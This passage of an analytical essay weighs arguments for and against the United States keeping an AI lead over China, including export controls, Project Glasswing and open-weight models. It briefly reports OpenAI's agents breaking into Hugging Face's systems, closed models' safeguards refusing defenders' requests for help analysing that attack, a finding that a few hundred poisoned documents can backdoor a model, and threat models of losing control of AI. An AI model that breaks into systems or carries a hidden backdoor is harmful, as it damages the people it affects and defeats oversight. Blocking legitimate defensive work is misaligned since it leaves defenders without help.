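Aschenbrenner argues that a lead might help because a treaty between near-equals would be unstable, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He thinks China would have little choice but to negotiate once it saw that it was going to lose. The United States could then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

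Aschenbrenner's precedent is the control of nuclear weapons, which only partly supports his case. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, many countries without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. But when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, while it alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union refused and built its own. A large country that is behind may prefer to catch up. He also recognises that a losing side would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres before the gap became permanent.

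### Spending the lead

Amodei's early essays are more about winning a lead than about using it for safety. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by protecting its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this advantage to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. Eventually even its rivals would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

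Three months later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei added that a short lead might become a long one. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while, and might then extend their lead by using AI to help build better AI. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still enjoy the scientific and medical benefits.

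As early as June 2024, Aschenbrenner proposed using a lead for safety. He wanted the democracies to have a lead of about two years so that they could "cash in" parts of it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. A developer might need to stop for six months during this period to check that its systems were under control. It might also move much of its computing power from making models more capable to alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. A developer with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month stop, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

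That subtraction assumes that both sides move at a steady pace, which he does not expect. He thinks that during an intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones, so a six-month stop would then set the leader back more than at any other time. A rival that had stolen the leader's model could also start its own intelligence explosion, take fewer precautions and overtake the leader. He therefore considers better security at the laboratories the most urgent task.

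Amodei was making a similar proposal by the time he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. He expected only a slight slowdown from this, and thought that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was impossible.

The 2028 paper is weak on whether developers would spend a lead this way. In it, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. None of these would require an American company to use the extra time for testing, and competition with other American companies would give it a reason to build a more capable model instead. Amodei addressed this gap a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained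 with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any release it judged unacceptably dangerous. The safety case for a lead is much stronger with this proposal.

Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects the competition to have no end. This makes it harder to decide when to give up some of a lead to address a danger. Aschenbrenner expects one critical period and would save the lead time for it. If the competition never ends, a month used on one danger is not available for the next, unless export controls keep adding to the lead.

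### Slowing the follower or running faster

A leader can widen its lead by the same number of months either by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but the effects on safety are very different. Suppose, for example, that the leader will reach some dangerous ability in January 2028 and the follower six months later.

| Case | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | January 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months |
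| Leader speeds up by six months | July 2027 | July 2028 | 12 months |
| Follower slows by six months | January 2028 | January 2029 | 12 months |
| Follower slows and leader waits six months | July 2028 | January 2029 | 6 months |

If the leader speeds up, the extra time comes out of the period before anyone has the ability. Defenders get longer to work with the finished system but have to be ready for it sooner. If the follower slows down, nobody has to hurry, and the leader can delay its own system by six months and still keep its original lead. The example also assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's, which distillation makes doubtful.

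Anthropic's requests are mostly about slowing the follower. On chips, the company points to federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion in diverted servers. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of these chips but not their remote use. The House passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

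Anthropic wants a law stating clearly that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal. It also wants to make it easier for laboratories to share information about this practice with each other and with the government.

Better security at the laboratories would slow China too. Aschenbrenner estimates that someone could pass on the essential methods behind a leading model in an hour-long phone call. Stolen model weights would let China catch up at once, however few chips it had.

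However, Amodei has never relied only on slowing China. His 2024 strategy included scaling quickly, and in 2025 he wrote that export controls were not "a way to duck the competition" and that companies in democracies would still need better models than China's. Exports of American AI, Anthropic's third request, would take customers from Chinese companies, but they would also give American companies more money for faster development. The programme that supporters have proposed therefore does not fully fit the premise that haste is unnecessary.

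### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for competition over safety practices, as opposed to ordinary racing, where a company moves faster or takes less care because a rival might get there first. One company adopts a safeguard, customers and regulators come to expect it, and other companies follow so as not to look worse. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave, and Amodei hopes other companies will publish their own and compete to make them good.

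Safety frameworks are probably the best example so far. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's theory, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so it is hard to know how much the other two companies were imitating Anthropic.

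Competition of this kind works less well when a safeguard is expensive and customers don't notice it. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and on some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Amodei worries that companies will remove such classifiers to save money. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping the safeguard but all are worse off if everyone does. He concludes that no company can solve the problem by setting an example, and that solving it may require government action.

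Rivals are unlikely to copy the safety practices of a developer whose models are falling behind, so a careful company that wants to lead on safety has to stay near the frontier. In practice, a race to the top on safety requires some competing to build more capable models.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best real example of using a lead for defence began in April 2026, after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic claimed that the model did this better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). The company did not make it generally available, arguing that attackers could exploit a broad release (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026).

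Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that build or protect widely used software, including Apple, Amazon Web Services and Cisco. The programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, was meant to give defenders "a head start". Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model*. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Developers have since patched both.

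Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The company also reported that the makers of Firefox, using the model, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger scheme with three levels of access for security professionals, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

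The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in cyber tasks. If that held for Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a model of similar ability by some time between August and November 2026. With the lead Anthropic wants by 2028, that would not have happened until at least April 2027, and perhaps April 2028. Large organisations can take months to install security fixes, so giving defenders the extra time could prevent many attacks.

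Nearly all the figures for Glasswing's results come from Anthropic. The total of 10,000 counts flaws found, whether or not anyone has repaired them, and the next capable model can still find the unrepaired ones. But the Firefox figure counts repairs, and it is good evidence that early access can help defenders.

The case depended on which developer built the model first. A developer planning to publish its weights could also have given defenders early copies, but it could not have withdrawn the model after publishing them. A less cautious closed developer could have sold access to everyone from the first day. Defenders' head start also ends when any other company, including an American one, releases a similar model without strong safeguards. Anthropic's lead over its nearest careless rival therefore matters more for preserving that head start than the US lead over China.

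The argument for keeping a lead also fits cyber defence unusually well, because a software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines. Defences against a new biological virus take far longer to produce and distribute, as Amodei pointed out in the dispute over open weights, so the same few months of lead would probably give much less protection against a virus.

### Which premises evidence can test

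Researchers can test whether the leading developers are more careful than those behind them by trying to break the safeguards on both groups' models and comparing what the companies disclose. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results.

Researchers can also investigate whether a wide lead makes developers more cautious. They can use formal models of races to predict behavior under stated assumptions, and study past releases to see how companies handled testing when rivals were close. Whether American laboratories could slow down without losing their lead depends on how much chip controls, security and limits on distillation slow Chinese ones.

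Researchers can also test part of the claim that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods, they would slow down when American developers did, and powerful AI would arrive much more slowly without the current leaders.

How much it matters who is first is the hardest question to settle with evidence, because the answer depends on what governments would do with systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic points to China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, which is strong evidence of how the Chinese government already uses AI. People who accept this evidence can still disagree about how much risk of an accident to take to keep that government behind.

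## The case that the argument produces the race it warns of

Several critics of the lead argument share its supporters' fear that an authoritarian government could control the most powerful AI. They object that trying to stay ahead makes an accident or a war more likely, and that almost anyone can use the argument to justify going faster. Some of their objections apply only to developers who hurry, but others apply just as much to slowing China down, which is mostly what Anthropic asks for.

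### Talking a rival into a race

The oldest objection is that declaring a race prompts rivals to race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, thought the real danger for each country was that everyone would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were racing.

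*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how, when one country races, its rival may conclude that it must race too or risk being dominated. The rival may also wrongly conclude that an agreement to hold back is impossible. The first country can then cite the rival's efforts as proof that it was right to race.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out that leading experts of two earlier generations wrongly believed they were in a race, rushed to win it, and regretted it. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Germany never came close to building one, and both men later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. This shows that people can race against a rival who isn't racing, but it is weaker evidence that racing creates rivals. The Soviet Union is a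 better example of that, since its spies stole secrets from the American project and the finished bomb gave the Soviets a reason to hurry.

Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, makes a similar objection to export controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). China responded to American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Triolo also recalls that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China AI race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

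Defenders of the lead can reply that the rivalry began before they talked about it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the talk of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced plan to lead the world in AI. China published the plan in 2017, six years before Altman and Amodei testified to the Senate. Amodei also believes China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States did.

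This reply shows that American laboratories did not start the competition, but they could still have made it faster or more dangerous. Triolo's examples are Chinese responses to export controls, so they are better evidence that restrictions provoke retaliation than that speeches do. The objection's importance also depends on whether China is trying to build superintelligence first, which is disputed.

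### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

Any developer can believe it is the responsible one and should therefore be in front. Three of the leading American companies began with some version of this belief.

In a May 2015 email that became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic to focus on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter asking for a pause. He said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He presented xAI as an alternative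 to OpenAI and Google.

Each founder thought powerful AI was coming anyway and trusted himself more than the people already building it. Each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about. A Chinese developer could reason the same way about all of these companies.

This problem remains even if developers are sincere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, refer to the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers can each take a dangerous step alone, and they honestly disagree about how dangerous it is, the one who most underestimates the danger will take the step. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

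The best reply is that one of these developers may really be more careful than the others, and outsiders can check, as they would under Amodei's proposal for independent testing. This is a good answer for established companies, but it requires someone outside the companies to judge which developer is more careful. When the three companies started, they had no models to test, so outsiders could judge only their founders' intentions.

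### When winning is unsafe

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that could justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. It defines superintelligence as AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing depends on assuming that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

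The first is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival succeeded. A racing state could avoid this risk in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and it would have no need to race either.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the project's size.
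- Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would let other states keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country too, so an American victory could end American democracy.

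Katzke and Futerman also give what may be the strongest case for racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

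They answer that an agreement could reduce the 20%, and in this example holding back would be the better choice if it fell below 10%. They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They expect verification to be feasible because superintelligence would require enormous data centres and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. That it would be easy to distinguish is doubtful, since the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their best models to the public. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training could make violations harder to detect.

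### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its motive. A country races if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. It therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. They find four assumptions behind the view that a country should do this out of self-interest:

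1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing, or is likely to.

Supporters of racing also argue that AGI could bring great benefits, so it is better to have it earlier; that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work; and that an intelligence explosion could soon give whoever reaches AGI first a decisive advantage.

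Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, but there are four other possible catastrophes:

- People could misuse an AGI that obeys them.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of disruptions could make society collapse.
- People could gradually hand over power to AI systems without ever deciding to.

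Technical research on making AI do what people intend addresses only the takeover risk directly. Addressing the other risks also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time.

Critics also dispute the claim that faster progress helps safety research. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrived. Much safety research is also meant to warn developers when a system is too dangerous, and such warnings are of little use if competition prevents developers from stopping.

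They then question the second assumption. A small lead may not be enough for world domination, and a large one may be hard to get because rivals can steal the leader's model weights, distil its models or sabotage its data centres. They also dispute the fourth, arguing that there was no real race to AGI in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country determined to win a race would not do.

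Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with a different set of payoffs for two countries at each step. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
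| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the first two rows, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the third, racing is at least as good as holding back, and better if the other country races. A country has a reason to hold back only in the last row, and only if it thinks the other is likely enough to hold back too, which with these numbers means a chance of more than one in three.

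This version of the argument therefore depends on cooperation being possible and valuable. But the table may overstate the payoff from racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for danger when both countries race, but a country that neglects safety while racing alone is in danger too. If the payoff from racing alone fell below 3, holding back would be the best response to a rival that also held back, even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

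Defenders of the lead can answer that China will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they think none is. They also admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement. As an alternative, they consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They are undecided about it because it could lead to military escalation and would probably only delay progress.

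In October 2026 they made a broader case with Matthew Rendall, an international relations scholar. The triple risk in their title is that the United States might lose the race, start a war, or lose control of superintelligence along with everyone else. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that the race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already come into conflict.

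Rendall and colleagues recommend doing more AI safety research and sharing the results with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research in the same way would not require a treaty, and a leader could do it without giving up its lead. The paper synthesises existing research, and two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so it extends that argument more than it independently confirms it.

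### How large a lead, and when to spend it

People who want a lead for the sake of safety rarely say how large it needs to be. Aschenbrenner is an exception. He suggests two years, with perhaps six months of that spent on safety. Anthropic's paper on 2028 gives a target but does not say what would make the company slow down, or for how long.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell further behind. The American government would also have to want strict safety rules once it was ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants them.

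A larger lead is always better for military superiority. A developer that wants a lead for safety needs enough time to solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, so it can always argue that it needs a few more months before slowing down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to suggest a better rule. In the model, a developer can safely handle only a certain level of capability at any time, and safety research raises that level. The developer should stop whenever its next system would exceed that level, however close its nearest rival is.

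Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that nobody can know in advance how many months safety will take, and that a lead is useful because it gives a company the option of slowing down, just as people save for emergencies they can't predict. But competition will tempt a company never to use its lead to slow down. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous releases is only a partial solution, because a company could still use the model internally or train a stronger one.

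### The rival as a reason not to regulate

The threat of China is also a convenient reason to put off regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. One of his examples is the failed proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years, whose supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

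Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this belief depends on three false premises. The first is that going faster produces a lasting lead. Against this, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His figure, like Stanford's later one, measures test scores rather than time, but even a six-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or rebuild a regulator.

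The second premise is that regulation seriously slows innovation. Abiri argues that good rules often help by reducing uncertainty, and he cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research is only limited evidence about AI, where a company could lose first place because of a few months of mandatory testing.

The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri instead expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. He takes these three periods from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

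Anthropic can reply that it wants both a lead and mandatory testing, so Abiri's criticism applies to Ted Cruz and to OpenAI's position in 2025 but not to the argument for keeping a lead. That is logically correct, but in politics, once officials agree that the United States must stay ahead, any company can claim that a rule it dislikes will help China. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 the Trump administration was still citing the risk of losing ground when it resisted calls for a slowdown.

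### Slowing China instead of hurrying

Katzke and Futerman say that keeping a general technological lead over China does not require a race to superintelligence. Slowing China and using the months gained for testing would avoid much of the danger that critics see in racing.

The objections about who counts as responsible and when to stop still apply, but legally binding independent testing could answer much of both without requiring closed developers to give up their lead.

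The danger of provoking China is harder to avoid. In all of Triolo's examples, China retaliates against attempts to slow it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such attempts as part of racing when the aim is to reach AGI first. If China's leaders believe that AI could disable their nuclear weapons, a two-year American lead will frighten them however carefully American companies use it.

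## The case for American open-weight models

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China think that keeping models closed is the wrong way to do it. Startups, universities and governments around the world want models they can download and modify, and if American companies don't supply good ones, these users will build on Chinese ones. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that the United States is already losing ground to China because it fears open models. Supporters of American open weights also say that Chinese models are a security risk, that openness helps research, lowers prices and spreads power, and that closed developers can't keep their secrets anyway, though some of these claims are much stronger than others.

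### From Llama to Muse Glimmer

Mark Zuckerberg set out most of the case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published in July 2024 when Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that developers wanted to adapt models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that Llama 3.1 cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI products. He also thought China's spies would steal American models even if they were closed, so closing them would mostly hurt American startups and universities.

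The White House adopted part of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wanted leading open models built on American values, because open models might become global standards in some areas of business and research. But it left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly.

Meta was losing ground by the time Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) on 4 August 2025 with the Interconnects essay *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and compared Meta to a single runner racing a team. He wanted at least one American laboratory to work only on open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips. Slashdot quotes his estimate that access to that many chips would cost at least $100 million. By "truly open" he meant that developers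 should ideally publish their training data and code as well as the weights.

OpenAI released gpt-oss the next day, its first open language model since GPT-2, as Interconnects noted. Meta kept its next leading model, Muse Spark, closed, but returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg wanted American open models to become the best in the world but opposed restricting foreign ones. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released an open-weight model in July.

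The open letter of July 2026 came in the middle of these releases. Microsoft organised it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories opposed restrictions. They also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, but they didn't promise to release any models themselves.

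According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the Little Tech Association had written to the White House two days earlier on behalf of 179 startups to defend access to foreign open-weight models, which many startups use because they are cheaper. These startups want good, cheap weights and have little reason to care where they come from, so their support for openness is not necessarily support for American models.

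### What the adoption figures count

Most evidence that developers prefer Chinese open models comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses both to track about 1,500 major language models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives newer figures for individual companies. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy memo from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites Hugging Face's breakdown by country.

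| What is counted | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of major language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of Hugging Face downloads | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Manhattan Institute |
| Downloads by company | 2026, to August | Alibaba: over 3 billion in six months | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million | Rai |
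| Share of new derived models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Lambert and Brand |
| Derived models by family or company | August 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506 | Constellation Research |
| Share of tokens from the leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | At most 27% | Lambert and Brand |

A download is any request for a model's files. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts once, while an automated test that fetches the model every night counts every time. As a result, small models (those with fewer than 10 billion parameters) account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six entire companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

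The 3 billion figure for Alibaba needs particular caution. It works out to about 500 million a month, but Lambert and Brand counted only 154 million Qwen downloads in February, after a major release. The higher figure probably covers many more kinds of model. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derived models, about twice the number Hugging Face finds for Qwen.

A derived model is an adaptation of an existing model, usually made with further training. The counts cover only published and labelled models, so they miss companies' private adaptations. Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, are the closest measure of actual use, but the token figures cover only OpenRouter's customers. The 73% in the table is a share of the traffic to the ten most popular open models only. When closed models are included, Chinese laboratories' models handled more than 45% of OpenRouter's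 weekly tokens in April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute.

These measures all show a Chinese lead, though some American models do well. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as its comparison model six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super had 11 times as many after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its comparison model. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that it was impossible for anyone to overtake Qwen overall in 2026, but he saw opportunities for competitors at particular model sizes.

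### Influence over standards

Lambert argues that sharing a technology wins its maker attention and soft power, as it did with open-source software. Researchers study an open model, programmers write tools for it, and later products build on that research and those tools.

However, a company has much less control over published weights than over a subscription service. Alibaba cannot switch off a downloaded copy of Qwen or raise its price. Users also switch between large models quickly. Meta's models produced 37% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27% a month later. If users switch this fast, China's lead in large models gives it little lasting influence, and a lead would give the United States little as well.

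Small models seem to stay in use longer. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, notes that a small model for sorting or searching text can run millions of times inside an application without attracting attention. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still account for about a tenth of new derived models, despite few recent releases. The argument about standards is therefore most convincing for small models.

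### Security and censorship in Chinese models

In the Manhattan Institute's memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer worry about the security of Chinese models and the political views built into them. Government tests have found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse than American ones. But American alternatives would not remove that danger, because an attacker could still download the Chinese model. The American models would protect their own users, including people who rely on the code the models write.

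The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the topic had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results don't show that anyone planned the flaws, which could be a side effect of training the models to avoid certain subjects.

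Censorship affects users too. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, even in English and when run on the user's own machine. An English-language product built on such a model may pass these narratives on to people who don't know where the model came from.

Hidden sabotage is harder to assess. Anthropic and AISI have shown that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can give a model a secret weakness. Gupta, Fuller and Speer acknowledge that there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has done this. An American open-weight model would be about as hard to check unless its developer published the training data, as Lambert wants. But Chinese law could not oblige its developer to help Chinese intelligence.

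A closed American model would also avoid these problems, but it doesn't suit users who have to run a model themselves. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, so they finished the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Closed developers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does, but a company may be attacked before it has approval.

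### Research, prices and power

Researchers need weights to study how a model works and try new ways of training it. Much of the recent academic work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, has used Qwen. Signatories of the letter organised by Microsoft add that many outside experts will find flaws that a closed developer misses.

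Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software, although supporters often liken the two. Programmers can read and repair software, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to know everything the model will do. Much research also doesn't need the strongest models. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models that outsiders could examine while the full models stayed closed.

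Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition among them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Some of the price gap between Chinese and American models may be temporary, though. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Instapundit's *JAMES PETHOKOUKIS*, doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic charge more because they don't have enough computing power to meet demand.

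American companies could make their open models more attractive just by licensing them more permissively. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

Zuckerberg has consistently argued that openness prevents a few companies from controlling AI. In August 2026 he warned that concentrated control of superintelligence would leave everyone else worse off, according to Fortune. Open weights also protect users from losing access. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. It could not have cut them off from weights they had already downloaded.

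But NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has warned that open weights may create only the perception of more competition, while a few companies still control most of the computing power and talent. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese open model released had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Few organisations can run models of that size, so publishing them gives a lot of power to cloud and chip companies, many of which signed the letter. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks Meta's approach would end with AI replacing humans, however widely companies distribute it, and he wants governments to arrange a pause.

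### If secrets leak anyway

Zuckerberg's claim about theft is the most direct challenge to the argument for keeping a lead. If China will steal every important model, keeping models closed gives the United States no lead and only denies them to American startups. A model's weights fit on a portable drive, and he thought most technology companies were far from able to stop a determined foreign spy.

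Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* replies that the risk of theft is a reason to improve security, not to give models away. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while publishing the model makes it available to criminals and terrorists too.

Chinese models have also stayed about half a year behind American ones. This would be surprising if their developers regularly obtained the weights of the best American models, although a government could be keeping stolen models secret. Distillation is a better example of a leak, because a closed developer has to show its model's outputs to customers. But distillation takes time and copies only part of a model's ability, so closed developers keep a lead of some months. The argument for keeping them ahead depends on that lead, and Zuckerberg's claim doesn't show that it is worthless.

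### The Manhattan Institute's trade

American open releases, like Meta's, depend on decisions that companies can reverse at any time, so users can't count on future releases. Gupta, Fuller and Speer want to make releases regular by offering the antitrust safe harbour that the laboratories have asked Congress for. A safe harbour is a legal guarantee that companies can cooperate on specified matters without liability.

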